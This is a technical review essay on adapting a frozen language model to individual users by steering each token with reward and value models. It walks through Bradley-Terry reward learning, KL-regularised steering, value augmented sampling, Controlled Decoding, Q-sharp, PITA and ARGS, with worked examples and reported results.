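# Personalising a frozen language model with interchangeable reward and value models

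## Background: frozen models, reward models and value functions

Guided decoding adapts a large language model to a particular person without retraining it. A second model, usually a smaller one, scores possible continuations by how well they suit that person, and the scores shift the language model's choice of each next word. To serve somebody else, an operator swaps the scorer or changes a few numbers in it, without changing the language model. Most of the founding papers date from 2024 and used models of about 7 to 8 billion parameters, which are small by 2026 standards. Nearly all the method's parts come from the older practice of training language models on human feedback.

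### How a language model picks the next token

A language model generates text in tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. "Learning" may be a single token, or the model may build it from "learn" and "-ing". The full set of tokens is the model's vocabulary. Meta's Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, according to the mathematical tutorial *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026). At each step, the model uses the prompt and the text so far to compute one number for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns these numbers into probabilities that add up to one. The software then draws a token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process until it draws a token that marks the end.

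The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product. With $x$ for the prompt and $y$ for an answer made of tokens $y_1, y_2, \dots$,

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \pi(y_1 \mid x)\,\pi(y_2 \mid x, y_1)\,\pi(y_3 \mid x, y_1, y_2)\cdots$$

The weights are the billions of numbers inside the model that determine these probabilities. Training changes them a little at a time. Freezing a model stops these changes, so the same text always yields the same probabilities. Freezing is also routine in ordinary training from human feedback, where, as Lambert explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a frozen copy of the starting model is used to measure how far the trained one has drifted. In guided decoding, the frozen model, called the base model here, writes the text. The operator can still intervene after the model outputs its probabilities and before the software draws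 a token.

### Learning a reward from choices

An intervention needs some measure of what people like. Developers usually get it by showing a person two answers to the same prompt and asking them to pick one. These choices cost less to collect than answers written by experts, as Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) point out in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*. Developers then train a reward model on the choices to give a score $r(x, y)$ to any complete answer $y$ to a prompt $x$.

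The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians devised in 1952 for paired comparisons. It gives the probability that a person picks answer A over answer B as

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If A has a reward of 2.0 and B a reward of 0.5, the gap is 1.5 and the formula predicts that people pick A about 82% of the time. If the rewards are equal, it predicts 50%. Adding ten points to both rewards doesn't change the prediction. The formula uses only the gap, so a reward has no meaning as an absolute grade.

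Developers commonly build a reward model by adding a small layer to a language model. The layer reads the model's internal state at the last token and outputs one number. They then adjust the weights to reduce the loss $-\log P(\text{chosen} \succ \text{rejected})$ over all the comparisons. In the example, a person who picks A adds a loss of 0.20. A person who picks B adds 1.70, and reducing that loss pushes the two rewards closer together. The resulting model scores only finished answers.

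### Why one reward serves some people badly

Developers have usually pooled many people's choices and fitted one reward model to all of them. Suppose that 80% of users always pick the longer of two answers and 20% always pick the shorter. The best-fitting reward gap between the longer and shorter answers is $\ln(0.8/0.2)$, or about 1.39. The fitted gap would be the same if every user picked the longer answer 80% of the time. In the divided population, the model therefore always ranks the answers wrongly for the 20% of users who prefer the shorter one.

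Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for facts that affect people's choices but that the reward model isn't given, such as who made the choice. They proved that when such context exists, training a reward model on pooled choices ranks answers by their average probability of beating the alternatives, as the Borda count voting rule does. This ranking takes little account of how much each person has at stake. In their hypothetical example, a chatbot for college applicants is trained on feedback mostly from richer families, who would rather read about other things than Pell Grants, the American aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to leave the grants out, which benefits most users slightly but deprives poorer ones of information they need to afford college.

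Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) measured the effect in *MaxMin-RLHF*, using GPT-4 to simulate two groups of users with different tastes. When the groups were equal in size, a single reward model predicted one group's choices with 67% accuracy and the other's with 70%. When one group was ten times larger, accuracy was 72% for the majority and 42% for the minority, which is below chance. They then used the reward model from the unequal groups to train a 7-billion-parameter language model. With GPT-4 as judge, the trained model's answers beat the original model's in 55% of comparisons by the majority's tastes but only 45% by the minority's, so training made the answers worse for the minority. Simulated groups are tidier than real ones, so the exact figures should not carry much weight.

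When users disagree, a Bradley-Terry model may also fail to fit their pooled preferences, even if it fits each individual. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) makes this point in general terms. For example, suppose half the users score A three points above B and C, which they like equally, while the other half score A and B equally, three points above C. When their choices are pooled, A beats B by odds of about 2.7 to 1, and B beats C by the same odds. Any Bradley-Terry model that matches those two results must predict that A beats C by odds of about 7 to 1, but the true odds are 20 to 1.

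Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) show in *Distortion of AI Alignment* that training on a pooled reward can serve users poorly even on average. They describe the pooled reward as the utility of a "mythical" user, and compare the average satisfaction that training on it delivers with the best average any model could have reached. In the worst case, the shortfall grows exponentially as individual choices become more consistent, though it may be much smaller in actual populations.

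Reward models often fail to reflect disagreement among annotators. In principle, two responses that split the vote evenly should receive nearly equal rewards. But standard practice reduces a split vote to one majority label before training, according to *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026). *Diverging Preferences* (2024) also found that reward models separated disputed pairs about as decisively as pairs on which annotators agreed, even after training on every annotator's label.

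Another remedy is to train a single model as a compromise between groups. Chakraborty and colleagues learned a separate reward for each group and trained one model to please whichever group was worst off. In the same simulation, both groups then preferred it to the original, by 57.5% and 60%. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, report that this approach does poorly when the worst-off group is also a minority. They raised win rates by up to 20% by learning traits that the groups share. Such compromises work as long as people's tastes are compatible, but if one person wants two sentences and another wants two pages, no single answer will satisfy both.

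### Raising reward while staying close to the base model

Whether the reward belongs to a crowd or to one person, chasing it without restraint is a mistake. The reward model is an imperfect stand-in for human judgement, and the base model has abilities, such as writing coherent sentences, that the reward may not cover. The usual goal therefore has two terms. The first is the average reward. The second is a penalty for moving away from the base model, in the form of the KL divergence (short for Kullback-Leibler):

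$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)}$$

It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they separate. The task is to find the distribution $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] - \frac{1}{\beta}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}})$$

where $\beta$ is the steering strength. A larger $\beta$ makes the penalty cheaper. The solution has a simple form:

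$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y'} \pi_{\text{base}}(y' \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y')}$$

Each answer keeps its original probability, multiplied by the exponential of $\beta$ times its reward, and $Z$ rescales the results so that they add up to one. The proof is short. Substituting $\pi^*$ into the goal turns it into $\frac{1}{\beta}\log Z(x) - \frac{1}{\beta} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first part does not depend on $\pi$, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the best choice is the one that makes it zero, $\pi = \pi^*$. (Lambert and many others divide the reward by a constant, which is $1/\beta$ in this notation.)

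Suppose that the base model can give only three answers and that the user likes brevity:

| | Reward | β = 0 (base model) | β = 1 | β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the long answer | 0 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.01 |
| Probability of the medium answer | 1 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.13 |
| Probability of the short answer | 2 | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.86 |
| Average reward | | 0.50 | 1.06 | 1.85 |
| KL divergence | | 0 | 0.30 | 1.69 |

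Raising β from 1 to 3 increases the average reward by about three quarters and the divergence more than fivefold. According to Liu and colleagues, steering that is too weak barely changes the output, while steering that is too strong makes the model overfit the reward and lose coherence or drift off topic, which is one form of over-optimisation.

The sum $Z$ is easy to compute for three answers but infeasible for a real language model, because it requires a reward for every possible text. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows about $10^{51}$ different texts of just ten tokens. Developers who retrain the model avoid computing $Z$ by adjusting the weights until the output approximates $\pi^*$. Some use reinforcement learning, and others use direct preference optimisation, which works on pairs of answers so that $Z$, which is the same for both, cancels. Both methods store the preference in the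 model's weights.

### From rewards to values

A frozen model has to approach $\pi^*$ by another route, one token at a time. Here the reward model is of little direct help, since it judges complete answers and the decision about the next token comes long before the answer is complete. What the operator needs is a value function, which estimates from an unfinished text the reward that the finished answer will get. Its plainest version is the expected value, the average reward if the base model completes the text $s$ without steering:

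$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{base}}}\,[\,r(x,y) \mid s\,]$$

Another version, the regularised value, accounts for later steering and gives the best trade-off between reward and divergence. Both versions equal the reward when the answer is finished.

Suppose a user asks whether it will rain, and their reward is 1 for a brief answer and 0 for a long one. The base model can start with only two tokens, "Yes" with probability 0.25 or "Forecasts" with probability 0.75. After "Yes", the answer stays brief with probability 0.7, so the expected reward, or value, is 0.7. After "Forecasts", that probability is 0.2, so the value is 0.2. Before the first token, the value is $0.25 \times 0.7 + 0.75 \times 0.2 = 0.325$. Steering uses the difference between the values after "Yes" and "Forecasts".

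The example treats the value of *choosing* "Yes" and the value of the *text* "Yes" as the same number. In most of reinforcement learning they would differ. A chess move leads to many possible positions, depending on the opponent's reply, and the value of the move has to average over them. When software appends a token to a text, there is only one possible result. No reward arrives in the middle of an answer either, so nothing needs adding along the way. Writing $Q(a \mid s)$ for the value of choosing token $a$ after text $s$, and $s \oplus a$ for the text with that token added,

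$$Q(a \mid s) = V(s \oplus a)$$

Han, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) rely on this identity in *Value Augmented Sampling for Language Model Alignment and Personalization*. It lets a value function output a single number for each text instead of one for every token in the vocabulary. This makes the function easier to learn, but the operator has to run it on each candidate text separately.

Freezing the base model also keeps the correct expected values fixed. These values depend on how the model tends to finish a partial response, so they change whenever training changes the model. Han and colleagues attribute part of the instability of ordinary reinforcement learning to this change. Because the values depend on the model, a value function fitted to one base model may be wrong for another, even when the user is the same.

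### Where to store a user's preferences

Personalisation replaces the shared reward $r(x,y)$ with $r(x,y,u)$, which also depends on the user $u$. Some part of the system must then hold the information about $u$. *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2025) sorts the published methods largely by which part that is.

The most obvious way to personalise a language model is through its weights. A developer can train a small set of extra weights for each user, or retrain the whole model. The trained model can then write at its normal speed without a second model. But training is expensive, and Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024) stress in *GenARM* that a developer has to repeat it for every new set of objectives. Outsiders also cannot train a model if the company that owns it keeps the weights private.

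Preference prompting puts a description of what the user likes, or examples from the user's past, in the prompt. It needs no training and works immediately, so it is the natural baseline for any scorer in tests on real people. Xie and colleagues note that prompt length is limited, complicated user profiles require extra computation, and written profiles tend to go out of date.

A separate scorer changes neither the base model's weights nor its prompt. The operator needs access to the model's next-token probabilities but not its weights, and can serve a different user by swapping the scorer. However, a second model has to run while the first one writes, and Xie and colleagues warn that scorers can be opaque and vulnerable to adversarial inputs. Data is also still scarce, since one person rarely gives enough feedback to train a model from scratch. The categories can overlap, since some reward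 models take a written description of the user as input and so combine a scorer with a prompt.

Researchers developed external steering before applying it to individual users. In 2019 Dathathri and colleagues introduced PPLM, which used a small classifier to push a language model's output towards a chosen attribute. In 2021 Yang and Klein trained the classifier in FUDGE on unfinished texts so that it could guide a sentence from the first word. Han and colleagues count FUDGE among the closest forerunners of their value augmented sampling, which replaces the classifier with a value function.

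## Steering each next token with a value function

In value augmented sampling, which Han and colleagues introduced in May 2024, the operator first collects answers from the frozen base model and trains a value network on them. The network's estimates then raise or lower the probability of each candidate token as the base model writes. Han and colleagues also steered GPT-3.5 this way, through OpenAI's public interface.

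### Training the value network

The base model first answers a large set of prompts, and a reward model gives each finished answer a single score. For their personalisation tests, Han and colleagues asked for one-paragraph explanations of 15,000 topics, such as data compression and fruit wines.

The value network has to predict that reward from only part of a text. Han and colleagues built theirs from another language model, usually as large as the base model, and added a layer that outputs one number. The obvious training target is the final reward, repeated at every point in the answer. If an answer's reward is 1, the network should output 1 after every token. This target is correct on average, since similar openings recur with different endings, but it is noisy because a clumsy last sentence lowers the target for a good opening.

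They therefore used TD(λ), short for temporal difference learning, a standard method that mixes the final reward with the network's own estimates from later in the same answer. If $s_t$ is the text after $t$ tokens, and the finished answer has $T$ tokens and a reward of $r$, the target is

$$G_t = (1-\lambda)\,V(s_{t+1}) + \lambda\,G_{t+1}, \qquad G_T = V(s_T) = r$$

The setting λ ranges from 0, where the target is the network's estimate one token later, to 1, where the target is the final reward everywhere. Han and colleagues mostly used 0.95. At that setting, the final reward makes up 38% of the target 20 tokens before the end of an answer, but less than 1% 100 tokens before the end. Early estimates therefore depend almost entirely on later ones, which have to become accurate first.

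The mixture improved results. For a dialogue task, Han and colleagues also trained a network with λ = 1, keeping the rest of the procedure the same. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred the answers from the λ = 0.95 version in 65% of comparisons. On a summarisation task, setting λ to 0 lowered rewards slightly.

To choose between training runs, they cut answers off halfway, had the base model finish each one ten times, and averaged the ten rewards. Each average directly approximates the expected value, so they kept the network whose predictions came closest to these averages.

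### Reweighting the candidates

At each step of writing, the operator takes the base model's $k$ most probable tokens, appends each one to the text so far and runs the value network on the $k$ results. The new probabilities are

$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto \begin{cases} \pi_{\text{base}}(a \mid s)\, e^{\beta V(s \oplus a)} & \text{if } a \text{ is among the top } k \\ \pi_{\text{base}}(a \mid s)\, e^{\beta \bar V(s)} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

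where $\bar V(s)$ is the average of the $k$ values.

Suppose that two people ask how to restart a router, and that the base model can begin in three ways. User A wants instructions without a preamble. User B likes a friendly tone. With β = 1, the same base probabilities lead to different answers:

| First token | Base probability | Value for A | Probability for A | Value for B | Probability for B |
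|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "To" | 0.50 | 0 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.22 |
| "Unplug" | 0.30 | 1 | 0.54 | 0 | 0.13 |
| "Sure" | 0.20 | 0 | 0.13 | 2 | 0.65 |

For user A, the weight of "Unplug" grows from 0.3 to $0.3 \times e^1$, or about 0.82. The three weights add up to 1.52, and dividing each by that sum gives its probability. "To" and "Sure" have equal values for user A, so the odds between them stay at five to two. To switch from user A to user B, the operator replaces only the values.

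Adding the same amount to all three values would not change the next-token probabilities. Multiplying all three by ten would have the same effect as multiplying β by ten, so a β from one paper means little in another unless both papers' rewards have the same scale.

Han and colleagues usually set $k$ to 20, because running the value network on all 32,000 tokens in Llama 2's vocabulary would be far too slow. Giving the remaining tokens the average value prevents a serious distortion. Suppose that the top 20 tokens hold 95% of the probability, that each has a value of −1 and that β is 5. Without the average, the weights of these tokens would shrink by a factor of about 150 while the others stayed the same. The remaining tokens would then hold 89% of the probability, although none of the network's values favoured them. When Han and colleagues removed the average in a test, rewards fell considerably.

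On one summarisation task with β = 5, setting $k$ to 10 or 20 produced higher rewards than setting it to 100 or 200, perhaps because a small $k$ keeps the output closer to the base model. But a small $k$ also limits which user preferences the system can satisfy. With $k = 2$ in the router example, the operator would never run the value network on "Sure", so that token would keep its base probability of 0.20 however much user B liked it.

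### Single tokens or blocks of text

Mudgal, Lee and colleagues had described nearly the same method seven months earlier in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2023). They call the value function a prefix scorer and train it in two versions. The first uses the final reward as the target at every point in the response, as TD(λ) does with λ = 1. The second, CD-Q, uses the average of the scorer's own estimates for all possible next tokens, weighted by the base model's probabilities.

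They used the scorer to choose between blocks of text as well as to reweight single tokens. In blockwise decoding, the base model generates $K$ different continuations without steering, each $M$ tokens long. The operator keeps only the one with the highest value and repeats the process from there. $K$ replaces β as the control on steering strength.

If one block covers the whole answer, this becomes best-of-$K$, a common baseline in which the base model writes $K$ full answers and the operator keeps the highest-scoring one. With shorter blocks, the model has to generate much less text. Suppose an answer has four blocks, each with a 50% chance of suiting the user. Only one answer in 16 will have four suitable blocks, so the operator needs about 16 candidates when judging whole answers, but only about two per block when judging each block separately.

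When Mudgal and colleagues rewarded long answers, blockwise decoding needed only six candidates to match best-of-50 in both length and KL divergence. On helpfulness and harmlessness, blockwise decoding improved substantially on the base model, but best-of-K did better still. Token-by-token steering helped little. Blocks of 32 tokens, the longest they tried, gave the best balance between quality and divergence.

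Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Language Model Alignment via Integrated Value Guidance*, found the same pattern with GPT-2 models. Their trained value functions ranked chunks of text well but had little effect when applied to single tokens. A likely reason is that one token usually changes the expected reward by less than the value network's error, while 32 tokens can change it by more. The scorers in Controlled Decoding were imprecise even on finished answers, giving the higher score to the answer people preferred only 63% of the time, compared with 71% for the reward model.

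Token-by-token steering can still work. Han and colleagues obtained large gains with it on the same helpfulness and harmlessness data. The two teams used different base models, reward models, training targets and judges, so it is unclear why their results differ.

Controlled Decoding found more encouraging evidence that a scorer can be moved between models. Expected values depend on the base model, but a scorer that Mudgal and colleagues trained with Google's PaLM 2-XXS also steered two other PaLM 2 models about as well as best-of-K did. All three models belong to one family, and expected values may differ more between less similar models.

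### What the 2024 experiments found

Han and colleagues compared value augmented sampling with several rivals on summaries and on dialogue, using 7-billion-parameter LLaMA models. PPO (proximal policy optimisation, a form of reinforcement learning) and direct preference optimisation (DPO) retrain the model, while the 2021 classifier method FUDGE and best-of-128 leave it frozen. GPT-4 judged which answer was better:

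| Opponent | Win rate of value augmented sampling, summaries | Win rate, dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 75% | 80% |
| PPO | 60% | 67% |
| DPO | not tested | 65% |
| FUDGE | 60% | 65% |
| Best-of-128 | 49% | 54% |

For dialogue, the FUDGE baseline is the λ = 1 network described above. The DPO result is uncertain because it is 65% in the paper's chart but 55% in its text. PPO was a weak baseline on dialogue because Han and colleagues couldn't get it to train stably, despite trying three implementations and more than 20 combinations of settings. Their result is therefore little evidence about well-tuned reinforcement learning. The near-ties with best-of-128 are more impressive, since value augmented sampling needed at most about a sixth of the computation.

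In one summarisation test, PPO also over-optimised the reward. It earned higher rewards for conciseness, but GPT-4 preferred the summaries from value augmented sampling in 56% of comparisons.

Steering harmed an unrelated ability less than retraining did. The base model correctly answered 33.8% of a set of multiple-choice medical questions. It answered 25.9% correctly after DPO training for dialogue, and 31.1% when steered by a value network that gave the same win rate on dialogue.

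Han and colleagues tested whether adjusting β could personalise responses. In the verbosity test, the reward depended only on the length of the answer. As they raised β from 0 to 100, the average word count fell steadily, so an operator could choose almost any length in between. In the formality test, the reward came from a small classifier that distinguishes formal from informal sentences. An explanation of curtains began "What's up, curtain?!?" at low β and described "a type of window treatment used in interior design and architecture" at high β.

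The formality dial also changed the content. The casual explanation of peripheral vascular disease, a narrowing of the blood vessels, consisted of a single question: "What if there's no blood flowing through your arms and/or legs?" A formality classifier doesn't measure whether a text explains the disease, so nothing in the reward discouraged this. Han and colleagues published sample texts for formality but no measurements, and they tested neither dial with users. The tests show that one number can control a style, but not whether users could find a setting they liked.

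Steering also worked better when the value network was more accurate. As Han and colleagues increased its training set from 32,000 to 64,000 and then 96,000 examples, its mean squared error fell from 0.85 to 0.81 and then 0.68, while the reward of the steered answers rose from 0.29 to 0.36 and then 0.41. This trend matches the theory, though three points from one experiment can't establish a general law. The examples are answers scored by the reward model, so producing more takes computing time but none of the user's time. However, more examples can't correct the reward model, and if its scores don't match what a user likes, even a perfect value network will steer towards the same mistake.

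### Why the expected value is the wrong quantity

*Q♯* (pronounced "Q-sharp"; Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that Han and colleagues' formula is not the solution to the usual goal of a high average reward and a low KL divergence from the base model, although they present it as such.

The correct probabilities follow from the ideal distribution over complete answers, $\pi^*$, which multiplies each answer's base probability by $e^{\beta r}$. To find how often $\pi^*$ continues a text $s$ with token $a$, one adds up all the answers that continue that way:

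$$\pi^*(a \mid s) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(a \mid s)\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}\!\left[e^{\beta r} \mid s \oplus a\right] = \pi_{\text{base}}(a \mid s)\; e^{\beta V_\beta(s \oplus a)}$$

$$V_\beta(s) = \frac{1}{\beta} \log \mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}\!\left[e^{\beta r} \mid s\right]$$

$V_\beta$ is the regularised value. The steering rule has the same form as before, but the average is of $e^{\beta r}$ instead of $r$, which gives the best possible endings much more weight. The extra weight is appropriate because later tokens will be steered too. The expected value is correct only if the operator steers one token and then lets the base model finish alone.

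Zhou and colleagues illustrate the error with a small tree. The left branch always earns a reward of 0.1. On the right branch, the base model earns 1 with probability 0.05 and nothing otherwise. The expected values are 0.1 and 0.05, so steering by expected value favours the left. But the right branch leads to one more choice, and at that point a steered model can pick the ending worth 1. If the base model takes either branch half the time, the results are:

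| | β = 1 | β = 10 | β = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regularised value of the left branch | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Regularised value of the right branch | 0.08 | 0.70 | 0.97 |
| Average reward, steering by expected value | 0.11 | 0.44 | 0.11 |
| Average reward, steering by regularised value | 0.11 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At β = 1 the two methods perform about equally well, and even the regularised value slightly favours the left branch. At β = 10 they differ greatly. If an operator increases β further to please a user more, steering by expected value earns less reward, because it sends nearly every answer down the left branch.

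Writing a joke has a similar structure. A bland opening reliably leads to a mildly pleasant answer, while a comic set-up leads to a very funny one only if the model then produces a good punchline. If the unsteered base model rarely does, the set-up has a low expected value, even if the user loves jokes and the scorer can recognise a good punchline.

Steering by expected value can also move the output further from the base model while getting less reward. In the tree, this happens at high β if the base model takes the left branch less than about 5% of the time. Forcing it to go left then produces more KL divergence than guiding it to the best ending on the right.

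The objection applies less directly to Controlled Decoding. Mudgal and colleagues optimise an objective that weighs the gain in expected value from the next token against the divergence at that token alone. Their formula solves this problem exactly, and they note that the objective is more restrictive than the usual one for whole answers.

For small β, the regularised value exceeds the expected value by about $\beta/2$ times the variance of the reward over the base model's possible endings. If the user would like every ending about equally, the two values are nearly the same, so the choice between them matters little.

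If the reward can only be 0 or 1, the expected value is the probability $p$ of success, and the regularised value is $\frac{1}{\beta}\log(1 - p + p\,e^{\beta})$. An operator who already has an expected-value network for such a reward can convert its outputs without retraining. For graded rewards, such as a score for humour, the expected value is not enough, so Zhou and colleagues train their network to predict the whole distribution of rewards. They can then calculate the regularised value for any β, which lets an operator adjust the steering strength without retraining.

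Q♯ also changes the training data. Value augmented sampling learns only from answers the base model wrote by itself, although steering may later lead to text that the base model would rarely produce. In Q♯, the steered model writes the beginning of each training answer and the base model finishes it. After the first round of training, the improved network helps produce the data for the second.

Chakraborty, Ghosal and colleagues (2024) made a related criticism in *Transfer Q*, arguing that endings written by an untuned base model are a poor guide to what steering can achieve. They used an already tuned model to write the endings instead, and reported up to 1.45 times the average reward of Controlled Decoding. However, their method needs a suitable tuned model, and personalising a frozen model is appealing partly because nobody has to train one.

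### Tests on mathematics problems

Zhou and colleagues tested Q♯ on primary-school word problems (GSM8K) and high-school competition problems (MATH). They used a 1-billion-parameter value network to steer 8-billion-parameter Llama models. Their baseline, which steers by expected value, represents both Controlled Decoding and value augmented sampling.

| Test and base model | Accuracy, unsteered | Accuracy, expected value | Accuracy, Q♯ | KL divergence, expected value | KL divergence, Q♯ |
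|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama 3 | 69.1% | 77.8% | 78.4% | 6.4 | 2.7 |
| GSM8K, Llama 3.1 | 82.9% | 84.5% | 85.1% | 7.4 | 3.7 |
| MATH, Llama 3 | 25.4% | 24.9% | 27.1% | 15.3 | 7.1 |
| MATH, Llama 3.1 | 43.9% | 45.3% | 46.7% | 26.8 | 8.7 |

Q♯ was more accurate than the baseline in every row, but by only 0.6 to 2.2 percentage points. In separate tests, its second round of training and its way of fitting the reward distribution each added roughly one or two points, so the regularised value may not account for the whole improvement.

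The difference in divergence is much clearer, with Q♯ moving less than half as far from the base model in every case. The formula for rewards of 0 or 1 explains why. Suppose one token leads to a correct answer half the time and another always does. At β = 10, the regularised value doubles the better token's probability relative to the other's, in line with its doubled chance of success. Using the expected value instead multiplies the ratio by $e^5$, or about 148. When Zhou and colleagues raised β, the baseline's divergence grew so fast that its accuracy fell below that of the unsteered model.

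Steering with the expected value sometimes works about as well as Q♯. *PITA* (Bobbili, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) reports results for a puzzle in which the model must find the path from the centre of a star-shaped graph to a given end point. Controlled Decoding, which uses the expected value, solved 98.6% to 99.9% of the puzzles, depending on the size of the graph, and Q♯ solved 97.0% to 99.9%.

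All these experiments use mathematics problems and puzzles, where an answer is right or wrong for everyone and a program can check it. None of them tests personalisation. No program can check whether a reply has the right amount of humour for one person, so the reward has to come from imperfect data about that person.

Bobbili and colleagues tested Q♯ with a learned reward, replacing the true marks with a reward model trained on pairs of better and worse GSM8K solutions. Q♯'s accuracy was 67.2%, below the unsteered model's 69.1%, so error in the reward model outweighed the theoretical advantage of the regularised value.

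The paper's own method, PITA, does not use a reward model. As in Q♯, the steered model writes the beginning of each training answer, up to a random point. The base model then supplies two endings, one drawn at random and one made by always taking the most likely token. A small network learns how often people or a judge would prefer the random ending, and the operator calculates an approximate regularised value from that probability. PITA reached 77.1%, close to the 78.4% that Q♯ achieved with the true marks, but its KL divergence was 6.2, more than twice that of Q♯. The approach is attractive for personal taste because people find it easier to compare two texts than to give a score. But PITA needs comparisons between endings of half-written answers over several rounds of training, which would require a lot of patience from a single user. In this experiment, a language model for mathematics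 supplied the comparisons.

### Errors over long answers

Even a correct formula depends on an imperfect network, and the operator may apply it hundreds of times in one answer. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025) prove in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* that small errors can accumulate. In one of their examples, the base model writes random strings of the letters a, b and c, and the user wants no c. Correct steering would choose a and b equally often. Suppose the network's estimate makes the steering factor 10% too large whenever the latest letter is an a. The steered model then chooses a about 52.4% of the time. This difference is hard to detect in a string of ten letters, but at 10,000 letters the distribution of the model's strings barely overlaps with the correct one.

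Errors do not accumulate if the value estimates are consistent with each other, meaning that they are exactly right for some slightly different reward. Fitting a network separately to many partial texts does not guarantee this consistency. Rohatgi and colleagues propose letting the software delete tokens as well as add them, with probabilities that depend on the values. They prove that this prevents the damage from growing with the length of the answer for a broad class of errors. Their experiments used balanced brackets, Python test cases and other tasks with clear rules, so the benefit for matters of taste is untested.

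Another way to limit the damage is to steer less often. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) consults the value network only where the base model is uncertain about the next token. It measures uncertainty by entropy, which is zero when one token is certain and grows as the probability spreads over more tokens. A threshold of about 1.0 generally worked best. The router example has an entropy of 1.03, so it would just qualify for steering. Halfway through the word "router", the base model would usually have only one plausible continuation, so the software would not steer there.

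Steering between 20% and 80% of tokens gave the best results for nearly all the Qwen3 and Llama 3 models tested. When every token was steered, raising β sometimes made answers less helpful. Steering fewer tokens allowed a higher β and gave better results. Choosing the same share of tokens at random worked less well, so it matters which tokens are steered as well as how many.

Hu and colleagues also offer an explanation for the weak token-by-token results in earlier work. When they trained a network to predict the final reward at every point, its values became nearly uniform after the first part of an answer, which left little to distinguish one token from another. They got better results by requiring only that the average of the values along an answer match the reward. On a helpfulness test, Qwen3-1.7B scored 1.8 without steering, 3.1 with the older training target and 5.5 with the new one.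 The judge was a reward model from the same series as the one that supplied the training rewards, which may have inflated the scores, although a smaller set of comparisons judged by GPT-4o showed similar trends. The tests covered helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty, which are shared standards rather than individual tastes.

An operator can also adjust β at each token by setting a minimum for the next token's average value. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (May 2026) shows that the distribution closest to the base model that meets this minimum is the base distribution reweighted by exp(β × value), with β just large enough to reach the minimum. For user A in the router example, the base probabilities give an average value of 0.3. A minimum of 0.5 requires a β of about 0.85, while a minimum of 0.3 or lower requires no steering.

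## Scoring answers that are not yet finished

A trained value network works with only one reward, so an operator must train both a reward model and a value network to serve a new user. Several methods skip the value network and steer with the reward model itself. However, most reward models learn from comparisons between finished answers, while steering requires a score for a fragment such as "Unplug the".

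### Treating the fragment as a finished answer

The simplest method ignores the difference. In *ARGS*, Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024) ran an ordinary reward model on the text so far plus each of the $k$ most probable next tokens, and combined the result with the base model's own preference:

$$\text{score}(a) = \log \pi_{\text{base}}(a \mid s) + \beta\, r(x, s \oplus a)$$

The software then picks the token with the highest score, or draws one at random with probability proportional to $e^{\text{score}}$. This is almost the same rule as in value augmented sampling, with the reward model in place of the value network. A new user needs only a reward model, which can differ from the base model in size and design.

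Khanov and colleagues tested ARGS on HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which crowd workers chose the more helpful and harmless of two chatbot replies. With a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model and β = 1.5, ARGS achieved an average reward 20% higher than the base model did when it always chose its most probable token. GPT-4 rated the ARGS answer at least as good as the base model's in 64% of these comparisons, but in only 54% to 55% when the base model used either of two standard random sampling methods. These percentages count ties in favour of ARGS, so it may have had no advantage over random sampling.

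As Khanov and colleagues raised β, the average reward increased up to a point and then fell. They calculated it with the same reward model that did the steering, so choosing fragments with higher scores eventually produced finished answers with lower ones. This differs from ordinary over-optimisation, in which the reward model's score keeps rising while real quality falls. Fragment scores can mislead. For example, a reward model that favours brevity may give every opening a high score because every opening is short, whether it leads to one sentence or two pages.

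Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) proved in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* that training does not rule out such errors. The Bradley-Terry loss contains only the rewards of finished answers, so a reward model can give fragments any scores without increasing its loss. For example, it could give every finished answer the right reward and every fragment a zero, and steering would then have no effect until the last token. Real reward models are unlikely to be this extreme, since a network that can judge finished answers probably applies some of what it has learned to fragments, but training does not ensure that it does so correctly.

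Problems appear in practice, especially in longer answers. Xu and colleagues had to reduce β from 1.5 to 0.4 on a benchmark of general instructions because ARGS produced gibberish at the higher value. In an example from Chakraborty and colleagues' *Transfer Q*, a user asks for JavaScript code to convert 31 to binary, and ARGS produces a list of unrelated conversion exercises. ARGS remains a common baseline. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) includes it, with β = 1.0 for HH-RLHF and 0.5 for four other benchmarks.

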